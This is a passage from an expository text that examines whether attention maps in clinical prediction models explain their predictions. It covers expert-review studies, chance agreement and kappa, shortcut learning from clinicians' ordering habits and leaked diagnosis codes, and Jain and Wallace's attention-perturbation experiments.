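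The two papers' interpretations of heart drugs show how flexible such judgements are. In the RETAIN example, heart drugs lowered the prediction, and Choi and colleagues took this as a sign that treatment works. In *RetainVis*, heart drugs such as bisoprolol and aspirin raised the prediction, and the team took this as a sign that the model had recognised people with heart disease. Both readings are medically sensible, but a reviewer who would accept either one is not testing whether the model moves the risk in the right direction.

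*RetainVis* also lets users change the model when they disagree with it. A user selects codes whose contributions seem too small or too large, and the tool retrains the model to minimise

$$L = e^{-s_{pos} + s_{neg}}$$

Here $s_{pos}$ is the sum of the contribution scores that the user wants to raise, and $s_{neg}$ is the sum of those the user wants to lower. Retraining reduces $L$ by moving the scores in the requested directions, usually in 10 to 20 small steps that take less than a second. $L$ depends only on the scores and the user's opinion about them, and unlike the error in ordinary training, it has no term for whether the patient developed the disease.

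The team made this possible by giving the model two embedding tables. One feeds the networks that compute alpha and beta, and the other contains the numbers that alpha and beta multiply. Retraining changes only the second table. A user can therefore raise the contribution of high blood pressure without changing any attention weight, so the correction would not appear in an attention map. All patients share the second table, so changing a code's numbers for one patient changes them for every patient whose record contains that code.

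The team demonstrated the tool with a fictional user, Jane, a data analyst with medical expertise. Jane finds a patient who developed heart failure but whose predicted risk was only 0.076. The patient's record lists high blood pressure, aspirin and the blood marker bilirubin, as well as serious injuries and painkillers. She deletes the injuries and related drugs, moves some visits closer together, and asks the tool to increase the contributions of high blood pressure, bilirubin, aspirin and ischaemic heart disease. The predicted risk rises to 0.600, with high blood pressure as the largest contributor.

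Jane changed three things at once, so the result does not show which of them raised the prediction. She also knew that the patient had developed heart failure, and high blood pressure was one of the four codes she had asked the tool to promote. That code could have received the highest score whether the model had at first relied on it, on the injuries or on the spacing of the visits. If a cardiologist now approved of the scores, the approval would not be evidence of how the model had originally reached its prediction, because the steering had already removed what the cardiologist might have disagreed with.

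Steering changes the model's calculation, and the new scores accurately describe the changed model. Only its predictions for other patients can show whether it is better. With help from medical experts, the *RetainVis* team steered the model on one patient with heart failure and one without, and found that the average predicted risk in a test dataset rose from 0.812 to 0.814. They called this an improvement in performance, but that is true only if the patients in that dataset went on to develop the disease. A change that slightly raised everyone's predicted risk would also produce the same rise.

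### Choosing between models by their maps

Developers can steer a model without any special tool by training several versions and keeping the one whose attention map looks most sensible. *Use of Attention Maps to Enrich Discriminability in Deep Learning Prediction Models* (Carrasco-Ribelles, Cabrera-Bean and colleagues, 2024) provides rare evidence of the downsides this choice can have. The study compared several model designs on the primary-care records of 500,000 people in Catalonia, all aged 65 or over during the study. The models predicted death within a year from about 250 variables, summarised for each year of the record.

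The simplest design had no attention, and another computed one attention weight for each year. A "domain-specific" design added a separate weight for each variable, and a "hierarchical" design gave every variable its own weight in every year. For the last two designs, the team also tried several kinds of network for processing the variables.

A family doctor on the study team judged whether the maps were clinically plausible, because no accepted numerical measure of this existed. The doctor was judging a study they had helped to run, which is a weakness, and with only one judge, the study can't show whether another doctor would have agreed. The published maps are averages over all the patients in the test set. They can show that the model generally gives more weight to recent years, but not whether the highlights suit any one patient, since an average can look plausible even when many individual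 maps do not.

The simpler designs spread their weights almost evenly, which the team considered less informative and less plausible. Some of the more complex designs gave more weight to recent years, which fits the fact that death in frail older people often follows an abrupt change. The team found the hierarchical design with a recurrent network the most plausible. It gave the largest weights to the number of chronic diagnoses, a frailty score and the number of hospital admissions.

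A model could rely heavily on last year's hospital admission and still give ten years equal weight, because these models read the record in both directions and the entry for each year contains some information from the others. The doctor may have preferred uneven maps because they resemble clinical reasoning, regardless of what the model was doing.

The more plausible maps came from models that predicted worse. Averaged over five performance measures, attention over years alone lowered performance by about 1 percent compared with no attention, and the best-predicting hierarchical design lowered it by 8.7 percent. That design failed to distribute its weights between years, so its map was not plausible either. The hierarchical design with the most plausible map predicted no better, so its loss was presumably at least as large. Most of the losses in performance came from predictions of death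 for people who survived.

Carrasco-Ribelles and colleagues suggest that a small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting in healthcare in return for more transparency and more plausible weights. This trade-off makes sense only if the plausible map also reflects how the model reaches its predictions. Otherwise, a hospital would accept extra false alarms in return for a map that only looks right to doctors. One of the study's peer reviewers asked how large a loss would be unacceptable. In their published reply, Carrasco-Ribelles and colleagues set no threshold and proposed that future work consult groups of clinicians.

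Another reviewer suggested comparing the maps with the patients' causes of death, arguing that if many had died of heart disease, the model should focus on variables related to the heart. Carrasco-Ribelles and colleagues could not do this because they had no data on causes of death. The comparison would have provided a standard other than one doctor's opinion, but it would still have measured only whether the maps were plausible.

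The team also compared the ten most heavily weighted variables in the domain-specific and hierarchical designs. The two designs shared seven of the ten when a recurrent network processed the variables. They shared two with one kind of convolutional network (which looks for local patterns), three with another, and none with a single plain layer. Two random sets of ten from 250 variables would share 0.4 on average, so an overlap of two or three is more than chance, but most of the list still differs. The plain layer's weights were nearly equal, so tiny differences decided which variables ranked highest, which makes the complete mismatch less striking.

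Two models can rely on different variables, so low overlap doesn't prove that either map is wrong. But it exposes a weakness of the review, because a doctor could approve two lists that share only two entries. Most of the 250 variables describe diagnoses, test results, frailty or use of health services, and a doctor could connect many of them with the risk of death in old age.

### Twelve specialists and a hundred random maps

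*Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification* (Zhao, Hu and Fang, 2026) describes a model that sorts patients in rehabilitation for rare diseases into four levels of risk. Twelve rehabilitation specialists independently rated 100 randomly selected attention maps from the model on four scales, each from 1 to 5. Researchers have used similar scales to rate explanations of models that assign codes to medical notes, and to survey which explanations clinicians prefer.

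| What the specialists rated | Mean rating | Agreement rate | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical relevance | 3.82 | 78.4% | 71.2% |
| Consistency with medical knowledge | 4.01 | 82.6% | 76.8% |
| Usefulness for deciding what to do | 3.54 | 73.1% | 62.4% |
| Potential to mislead | 2.31 | 81.2% | 23.6% |

The last scale improves on asking only whether a map makes sense, because it gives reviewers a chance to object. The paper does not define the positive rate, but if it is the share of ratings that answered yes, reviewers saw a risk that the map would mislead in nearly a quarter of their ratings. The specialists also noted that some maps emphasised unexpected features without a clear clinical reason. Zhao and colleagues described the ratings for relevance and usefulness as moderate and advised readers not to treat attention weights as definitive explanations.

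The specialists approved a fairly general pattern, judging by the example in the paper. The example map has four rows, for physiological readings, laboratory results, clinical notes and functional assessments, and one column for each of twelve weeks. For the patient, a 34-year-old woman with a muscle disease, the largest weights were on physiological readings in the first weeks and moved towards functional assessments and notes as she recovered. The clinicians found this reasonable, but the same would be true for almost anyone in rehabilitation, since staff watch vital signs closely while a patient is unstable and test function later. The map does not show which reading or assessment received the weight, so a specialist could approve it even if the model relied on a measurement that made no sense.

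The ratings also lack a point of comparison. The specialists could have been given, without their knowledge, some maps with shuffled weights or maps from other patients. If those maps had averaged 2, the actual mean of 3.82 would show that the specialists were responding to the pattern of the weights. An average of 3.7 would mean they were mostly rating the record or the general look of the map.

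Zhao and colleagues used expert review because they knew that attention weights can be poor guides to what influenced a decision. They wanted to find out whether the highlighted patterns were "genuinely informative or merely visually plausible". Specialists who see only a record and a map can't tell these apart, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave. But Zhao and colleagues later write that clinicians can examine which data, time points and comparisons with other patients "drove" a risk assessment, a claim that goes well beyond what the ratings support.

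### How often reviewers agree by chance

Zhao and colleagues do not define their agreement rate. It could be the share of specialists who gave the same rating, gave ratings within one point of each other, or gave ratings on the same side of the midpoint. Each definition would give a different percentage. Even a well-defined percentage can mislead, because reviewers who approve most of what they see will often agree by chance.

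If two reviewers each approve 90 percent of the codes on a list at random, without reading the codes or consulting each other, they will agree on 82 percent of them on average. Both approve a given code with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both reject it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the agreement that the researchers observed and $p_e$ for the agreement to be expected by chance. Then

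$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For the two careless reviewers, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0. If they agreed on 91 percent of the codes while still approving 90 percent each, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more reviewers. Zhao and colleagues list Cohen's kappa among the measures of their model's accuracy, but they do not report it for the specialists who rated the maps.

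Kappa works poorly when reviewers approve almost everything. If each approves 98 percent of the codes, they will agree on about 96 percent by chance, and a few disagreements can reduce kappa to zero. The remedy is to include codes that reviewers should reject, such as random codes from other patients' records, so that careful reviewers can agree on rejections as well as approvals.

Even a high kappa shows only that the reviewers apply a common standard, and three cardiologists who learned from the same guidelines will do so regardless of what the model used to make its prediction.

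### Three blinded experts and a figure of 82 percent

*Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors* (Lella, Nabi and colleagues, 2026) describes what is, on paper, the strictest of these reviews. Its model predicts gestational diabetes, which is diabetes that develops during pregnancy, from the records of 10,482 pregnancies at four institutions. Three experts, with backgrounds in obstetrics, endocrinology and metabolic risk in pregnancy, worked independently. For each test case, they received a ranked list of the ten factors that contributed most to the prediction. The experts were counted as agreeing with a factor if at least two of them considered it clinically plausible for that patient. They agreed with 82 percent of the model's factors, compared with 65 to 75 percent for three other models.

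The experts did not know which model had produced each list, so they could not favour the new one. They also did not know whether the model had predicted high or low risk, which made it harder to invent an explanation that matched the prediction. None of the looser studies describes precautions like these.

The 82 percent measures how many factors the experts approved, not how often they agreed with one another. For that, Lella and colleagues write that they measured Fleiss' kappa, but they give no value. The omission matters because a two-out-of-three rule raises the pass rate whenever reviewers lean towards approval. If each expert approves a factor with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least two approve is

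$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

With $p$ at 0.73 this comes to 0.82. Three experts who each approved 73 percent of the factors at random would have produced the published figure, with a kappa of about zero. The real experts no doubt agreed more than chance would predict, but the paper reports no figure that shows this.

The figure also reflects more than attention, because the lists combined attention weights with attribution scores computed after training. Lella and colleagues do not explain how they merged the two. They also report an "attention agreement" percentage for each of the three comparison models (logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting), although none of these has an attention mechanism. The lists for these models must have come from another kind of score, so the comparison mixes differences between models with differences between ways of ranking factors.

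Another difficulty is that this model's attention weights apply to other patients, not to factors such as glucose or age. Each pregnancy is a point in a network, and the weights set how much the model draws on similar pregnancies. Lella and colleagues describe adding up weights across types of link and points in time to get a score for each factor, but not in enough detail for anyone to repeat the calculation. In their worked example, the attention scores of six factors, led by glucose at 0.45 and body mass index at 0.25, add up to 1.10, whereas a single set of attention weights would add up to 1.

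The experts also had little reason to reject the factors they saw, because the team had cut 230 variables to just over fifty that it considered clinically important before the main comparisons. The experts would probably have approved many of any ten variables drawn at random from that set. Glucose was almost certain to be approved, since doctors diagnose gestational diabetes by measuring it. To interpret the 82 percent, one would need to know how many factors the same experts would have approved on random lists drawn from those variables.

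The most serious problem is that the paper describes the review in conflicting ways. In one passage, the three blinded experts did the review and the percentage covers every patient in the test set, which would mean about 1,570 patients and some 15,700 judgements per expert for the new model alone. In another, five medical professionals examined 300 randomly selected cases. A third defines agreement as the overlap between the model's top factors and those that clinicians identified themselves, which is a harder test than approving a finished list. The result is about 82 percent in every version. Different reviewers, cases and questions would be unlikely to produce the same number, and the paper does not reconcile the accounts. The blinded procedure is a good example for future studies, but the 82 percent is weak evidence even that the highlights were plausible.

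## How a spurious pattern can look clinically sound

Even a well-run review, with blinded experts and decoy codes, could miss a model that uses a medically sensible code for the wrong reason. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but is not the clinical relationship the model is supposed to use. In a photograph of a mole, the shortcut might be a ruler beside it, and anyone who saw the ruler highlighted would object. Shortcuts in health records are harder to spot because they usually have medical names. Doctors and nurses write the record while they treat the patient, so a code for a test or drug reflects both the illness and what they had already concluded about it. An attention map highlights the code but doesn't show which of these the model used.

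### Codes that record a clinician's suspicion

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much a laboratory test reveals apart from its result. Using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, they examined how well 272 types of test predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. They separated each test's result from the circumstances of the order, such as the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. The presence of an order was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after allowing for age, sex and race. In models built on pairs of consecutive tests, either the results or the circumstances improved the prediction for 174 types of test, and the circumstances predicted better than the results for 118 of these.

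White blood cell counts are one example. Of the patients with a normal count from a test at 4 am, 85.4 percent survived for three years. Of those tested at 4 pm, 93.0 percent survived if the count was abnormally low and 91.4 percent if it was abnormally high. The normal result was associated with lower survival because doctors seldom order the test at 4 am unless they are worried about the patient. Early-morning tests also come mostly from patients already in the hospital, but this accounted for only part of the difference.

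Suppose a model predicts death, and its attention map highlights "white blood cell count". A haematologist would approve, since an abnormal count can be a sign of infection or leukaemia. But the model may have responded only to the test being ordered. If its input includes a code for the test but not the result, it cannot have used the result.

Records of clinicians' actions can predict outcomes well, even without test results or vital signs. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million American hospital admissions, using basic details about the patient and the admission and the hospital's list of first-day charges. The charges showed what staff had done and used, but not test results or vital signs. On the usual scale, where 0.5 is guessing, the model for death in hospital scored 0.89, against 0.95 for a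 published model with full records. The comparison is rough because the two models came from different hospitals. It doesn't show whether the full-record model relied on clinicians' actions, but it does show that a model could achieve most of that performance by doing so.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood test that doctors order when they suspect a heart attack. A model can learn that patients with a troponin order are more likely to be having a heart attack, which the doctor who ordered the test already knows. If the result comes back normal, the doctor may rule out a heart attack while the model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered.

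Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the model is for. Agniel and colleagues argue that ordering patterns are a useful signal, and a hospital that only wants to forecast how many beds it will need has no reason to discard them. The same patterns are a problem for a model meant to warn staff of something they have not yet noticed. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that the usual checks for leaked future information cannot detect this problem, because the order was already in the record when the model made its prediction.

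Two evaluations tested models from the records company Epic that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, an early version scored 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Its score fell to 0.47 when the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first evidence that staff were planning treatment. An updated version's scores hardly changed, going from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when evaluators excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Such cut-offs also change which patients and predictions count, so the size of a fall does not measure exactly how much a model depended on clinicians' judgement. Still, the early version seems to have been of little use before staff suspected sepsis. A map that highlighted the lactate test would have looked equally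 sensible for either version, because lactate is relevant to sepsis.

### Codes entered when the answer was already known

American hospitals finalise a stay's diagnosis codes after the patient has left, so a model that uses those codes to predict death during the same stay relies on information finalised after the outcome. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how much this helps on MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of emergency and intensive-care patients at one American hospital. They gave three standard models only the diagnosis codes, and the best scored 0.976. The codes most strongly linked to death included cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues also reviewed 92 published studies that used MIMIC data to predict events within a hospital stay, and found that 37 used the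 diagnosis codes from that stay, although the codes come after discharge according to the dataset's documentation.

A reviewer might well notice something odd about "brain death", but septic shock and acute respiratory failure also ranked high in these models, and an intensive-care doctor would accept both as excellent reasons to predict death. The problem is when the codes entered the record, which a map of codes doesn't show. A label stating that a condition was present on admission doesn't solve this, because coders assign the label after they have coded the condition. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use the time at which the record system stored each entry.

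Other inputs can also contain information from after the time of prediction. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports an audit of a model that predicted death using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. An earlier version had also used the total length of the stay, which isn't known until the stay ends. Longer stays are associated with death, so a clinician would probably have found that input reasonable too. The team removed the input and replaced all the earlier results.

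The wording of clinical notes can leak the outcome a model is meant to predict. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) observes that staff may write about their plans for a patient's discharge before the formal decision. A model can then "predict" the discharge by picking up those plans. Developers usually filter out late notes and explicit discharge terms, but this does not reliably catch indirect hints.

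The same thing could happen with the invented patient's furosemide even if the dates were correct. Suppose that in May 2023 her doctor already suspected heart failure, prescribed the drug, and was waiting for a heart scan before entering the diagnosis. The model's high probability would then reflect the doctor's suspicion, and the cardiologist would still be right that furosemide is related to heart failure. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) describes this as detecting an outcome that staff already know about, not predicting it. Its example is a model that predicts death at the moment staff disconnect a ventilator, after the family has decided to withdraw care.

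### Treatment that hides risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, scoring 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. One of the less accurate methods produced written rules, including the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

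The rule described a real pattern in the data. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other patients with pneumonia. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home could have denied these patients the care that had kept their death rate low.

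The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma variable, but they were worried because they could not see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could fix this by changing one number.

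About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with lung disease or chest pain, like those with asthma, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they had not yet confirmed this.

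### The right code used in the wrong direction

Suppose the researchers had instead drawn an attention map for a neural network, and asthma was the most strongly highlighted entry. A lung specialist would approve of the highlight, knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, even though the network was using asthma to lower the predicted risk. Attention weights have no sign, so the map could look the same whether asthma raised or lowered it. The specialist would judge a dangerous model more favourably because of what they know about asthma.

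A signed score would give the reviewer a better chance of spotting a spurious pattern, because a reviewer is more likely to question a score showing that asthma lowers risk than one showing only that asthma is important. But this only helps if the reviewer firmly expects the effect to go in a particular direction. When heart drugs lowered RETAIN's predicted risk of heart failure, Choi and colleagues took it as a sign that the drugs work. Someone could similarly have explained the asthma result by supposing that people with asthma recognise breathing trouble early and seek help sooner.

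### A true risk factor that stands in for a hospital or its habits

A diagnosis appears in the record only if someone made it and had a reason to enter it. Agniel and colleagues note that payment rules may influence the billing code for a visit more than the patient's reason for coming does. They also cite research in which new diagnoses of depression rose sharply when medical practices had a financial reason to look for it.

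Two hospitals might have equally heavy patients but record obesity at different rates. One treats more severe illness and is paid for recording obesity, so its staff enter the code whenever it applies, while the other's staff rarely do. A model trained on data from both could learn to treat the code partly as a sign that the patient attends the first hospital. Because obesity is a risk factor for many diseases, a reviewer would have no reason to object to the model's attention to the code. If a third hospital began to record obesity more thoroughly, the model's risk predictions there would rise even though its patients were no sicker.

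No published case matches this example exactly, but Delphi-2M comes close. Its predictions depended partly on whether a person's history contained hospital records. Using SHAP, Shmatko and colleagues also found that diseases had more influence on predictions of other diseases from the same source, such as hospital records or patients' own reports. Heart attacks and septicaemia both come largely from hospital records. If an explanation of a high septicaemia prediction highlighted an old heart attack, a physician might accept it as a sign of frailty, but some of the heart attack's influence could come just from the person having hospital data available.

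Such patterns do not seem to dominate Delphi-2M's predictions. When researchers applied the model unchanged to Danish records, its average score fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. This small drop suggests that most of what the model learned is sound, but an average over hundreds of diseases can hide serious faults in the predictions for a few of them.

### How much a favourable review should change the estimate

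A favourable review is evidence that a model is sound only to the extent that sound models pass more often than models that rely on shortcuts. Suppose reviewers find the highlights plausible for 90 of 100 sound models and 75 of 100 models that rely on a shortcut.

| | Sound models | Shortcut models | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights look plausible | 90 | 75 | 90 / 165 = 55% |
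| Highlights look implausible | 10 | 25 | 10 / 35 = 29% |

Before the review, each model had a 50 percent chance of being sound. A favourable review raises that chance only to about 55 percent, because 75 shortcut models pass along with the 90 sound ones. An unfavourable review lowers it to about 29 percent. An unfavourable review is more informative because shortcut models fail two and a half times as often as sound ones, while sound models pass only 1.2 times as often as shortcut ones.

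These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for attention maps of health records. The calculation treats models as either sound or not, whereas a real model might use both the white cell count and the hour of the test. The conclusion depends most on how often shortcut models look plausible. If only 20 percent of them did, a favourable review would raise the chance of soundness from 50 to 82 percent. If 90 percent did, the same share as for sound models, the review would leave the chance at 50 percent.

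How often a shortcut passes review depends on which shortcuts are common. Reviewers would probably reject a map that highlighted the name of a hospital, but they would almost certainly accept one that highlighted asthma or troponin. They would catch more shortcuts if they could see when each code became available and whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. Researchers can estimate how often reviewers miss shortcuts by planting a known one in a model and testing whether they notice it.

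The starting estimate also matters. If earlier tests had given a model an 80 percent chance of being sound, a favourable review would raise this to 83 percent. Having more clinicians review the same map adds less than one might hope, because clinicians with the same training tend to approve a highlight for the same reason.

### What inspection has caught

The asthma rule is also the best argument for having people look at what a model has learned. A reader could see at once that the rule was wrong, without running an experiment on the model. But the rule was part of the model, which applied it exactly as written. The later model of Caruana and colleagues has the same advantage. It adds up a separate score for each variable, plus scores for ten pairs of variables, and readers can see every score on a graph. An attention map shows much less, only one set of quantities from the middle of a longer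 calculation.

The graphs also revealed problems that highlighting the variables on a map would have hidden. The graph for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, showed lower risk for patients with no measured value, which suggests that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because 91 percent of patients had a rate recorded as zero. The dataset used zero for rates that were normal or that nobody had measured, and it contained no values between 40 and 120.

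Checking a model's predictions against medical knowledge can also uncover faults. BEHRT did not receive patients' sex as an input, so Li and colleagues checked whether it still predicted male diseases only for men and female diseases only for women. It mostly did, but it predicted "male infertility" for some female patients. They traced this to the data, where 1,734 women and only 365 men had the diagnosis. Several of the original codes meant infertility in either sex, and the dictionary that translated them had mapped them to both "male infertility" and "female infertility", so the model had correctly learned faulty labels. The check worked because the prediction was plainly impossible, and it did not involve attention maps.

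Explanations can help direct such checks. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing* proposes using them to find suspicious inputs so that developers can remove those inputs before training the final model. A clinician's objection is more useful here than approval because it gives developers something specific to investigate.

A reviewer's objection can still have several causes. Ramadan and colleagues trained three models to predict death in hospital, and one ranked a superficial injury of the cornea, the clear front of the eye, as its seventeenth most important code. They suggest that staff may record such a minor injury only when a patient is stable enough for them to attend to it. If so, the model had learned a documentation habit, and a reviewer who objected to the code would have exposed a shortcut.

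But a strange highlight can also reveal a real pattern. Agniel and colleagues found in survival figures that a normal white cell count could be a worse sign than an abnormal one. A reviewer might well have rejected that idea, but it makes sense once the hour of the test is known. The map may also be unfaithful, as in the RETAIN example, where the visit with the largest attention weight contributed nothing to the output. The clinician would then be objecting to something the model had not relied on. To find out whether the model relied on a highlighted item, developers have to change the model or its inputs and see what happens to the prediction.

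## Tests that alter the attention weights or retrain the model

Researchers can test an attention map without a clinician by giving a trained model different attention weights and checking whether its prediction changes, or by training the same design again and checking whether the new model produces the same map. In the best-known experiments, from 2019, two pairs of language researchers worked on many of the same datasets, including hospital discharge summaries. The results of their two papers conflict much less than the contradictory titles suggest.

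### Comparing attention with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with large weights should also score highly on other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both expectations on several kinds of text, including film reviews, news articles, tweets and two datasets of discharge summaries from intensive-care patients. The Diabetes task was to classify summaries by whether they had received the diagnosis code for diabetes, and the Anemia task was to distinguish acute from chronic anaemia. The inputs were words rather than codes, about 2,000 per summary, and neither task involved forecasting.

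Their main model was a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, followed by an attention layer that weights each word's representation. For comparison, they trained a simpler model that represents each word without regard to its neighbours.

Jain and Wallace then scored every word in two other ways. The gradient is how fast the output would change if the word's input changed slightly while the attention weights stayed fixed. The leave-one-out score is how far the prediction moves when the researchers delete the word and run the model again. To compare each ranking of words with the ranking by attention, they used Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, it is

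$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of words that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Unrelated rankings give a tau of about 0, and identical ones give 1.

In the recurrent model, tau between attention and gradients averaged 0.38 for summaries classed as diabetic, 0.47 for the other summaries in that task, and 0.42 to 0.43 for anaemia. Using leave-one-out scores instead of gradients gave almost the same values. A tau of 0.38 means that the two rankings agreed on 69 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The correlations were statistically significant in every summary, but a text of 1,858 words contains about 1.7 million pairs, so even weak agreement will pass a significance test.

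The simpler model's correlations were higher, with taus of 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network weakens the correlation by mixing information from different words. But part of the difference arises because, with the weights held fixed, a word's gradient in the simpler model includes its attention weight as a factor, so the rankings by attention and gradient are bound to be similar. The leave-one-out comparison doesn't have this problem, and the simpler model's correlation was still higher there, by about 0.375 on average.

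Jain and Wallace found that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed more closely with each other than either did with attention. They use this to answer a possible objection, that tau is low because most words in a discharge summary are irrelevant and are ranked in arbitrary order. The same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. They concede that attention might still match the other measures for the few top words, which matters a great deal for expert review because a clinician looks only at those words.

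They also warn against treating gradients or deletions as ground truth. Single deletions can understate the importance of information that a summary repeats, so a faithful attention map could still correlate poorly with the leave-one-out scores.

### Different weights, same prediction

In their next experiment, Jain and Wallace shuffled the trained model's attention weights among the words in each text, leaving the word representations unchanged. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even for texts in which a few words had originally received most of the weight.

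They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost untouched. In tasks with two possible answers, the predicted probability could move by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$$

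Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and has a maximum of 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. Swapping weights of 0.7 and 0.3 between two words gives only 0.08.

For many texts, the search found attention weights that were almost as different from the originals as possible. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive in both cases. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output, so highlighting either one is misleading.

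That argument is a little too strong. In a recurrent network, the representation at "was" may already contain information from "waste". The prediction could then stay the same when the weights change, because information from "waste" still reaches the output through "was". The search shows that this prediction did not require these particular weights, but the highlighted word may still have been important.

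### Why the diabetes summaries resisted

Summaries classed as diabetic were an exception. Shuffling their weights changed the predictions considerably, and the search could preserve the output only with weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction drops when the model stops attending to them.

To see why, suppose the output before the sigmoid is a weighted sum of one value per word, with weights that add up to one. A telltale word such as "diabetic" has a value of 5, and every other word has a value of −3. With a weight of 0.9 on the telltale word, the sum is 4.5 − 0.3 = 4.2 and the probability is 0.985. If all of the weight moves to other words, the sum is −3 and the probability falls to 0.05. In a summary without the telltale word, every value is −3, so the sum is −3 whatever the weights are.

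For a patient without the condition, the map can take almost any form without affecting the prediction, because the model bases its answer on what is missing from the record and a map can only shade words that are there. Jain and Wallace found that very different weights could give much the same prediction for summaries classed as not diabetic. About four in five of their test summaries had no diabetes code. Most models that predict illness also deal mainly with people who will not get it, so a panel that reviews randomly chosen maps will spend much of its time on the least informative ones.

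### Five tasks on clinical notes

Finding a diagnosis in a discharge summary is an unusually easy task for attention because the summary may name the disease. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the experiments on harder questions, using notes from intensive care and from 7,174 patients who had hip or knee replacements at a Boston hospital. The notes averaged about 2,600 to 3,900 words per patient, depending on the task.

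| Task | Logistic regression | Recurrent, no attention | Recurrent with attention | Weights replaced at prediction | Tau with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.37–0.38 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Complications of knee surgery | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.38–0.49 |
| Complications of hip surgery | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.24–0.33 |
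| 25 acute-care conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

The four middle columns give the usual score, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Adding attention raised the recurrent network's score by 0.08 to 0.13, which brought it level with logistic regression on word counts but not clearly above it. The attention weights correlated modestly with gradients in the recurrent models and much more strongly (0.55 to 0.89) in the simpler models that represent each word separately. Jain and colleagues could alter the weights for most patients without changing the prediction in any of their model designs.

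The fifth column comes from a new experiment in which Jain and colleagues replaced the trained recurrent network's attention weights with weights derived from logistic regression. Logistic regression assigns each word a coefficient, and they turned the sizes of these coefficients into weights that sum to one. Scores barely changed for three tasks and fell by 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two, although the replacement weights often looked quite different from the originals. For one patient, the output was 0.798 with the original weights and 0.800 with the replacements.

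A clinician might find either map convincing, since logistic regression also gives more weight to words associated with the outcome. The similar scores are weaker evidence than the single patient, because a model's overall score can stay the same while many individual predictions change. The knee and hip results are also based on only 48 and 75 complications in the test sets.

An attention layer can make a model much more accurate even if its weights don't reliably show what the model used. These experiments separate the layer's effect on accuracy from the reliability of its weights, which developers tend to conflate.

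### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

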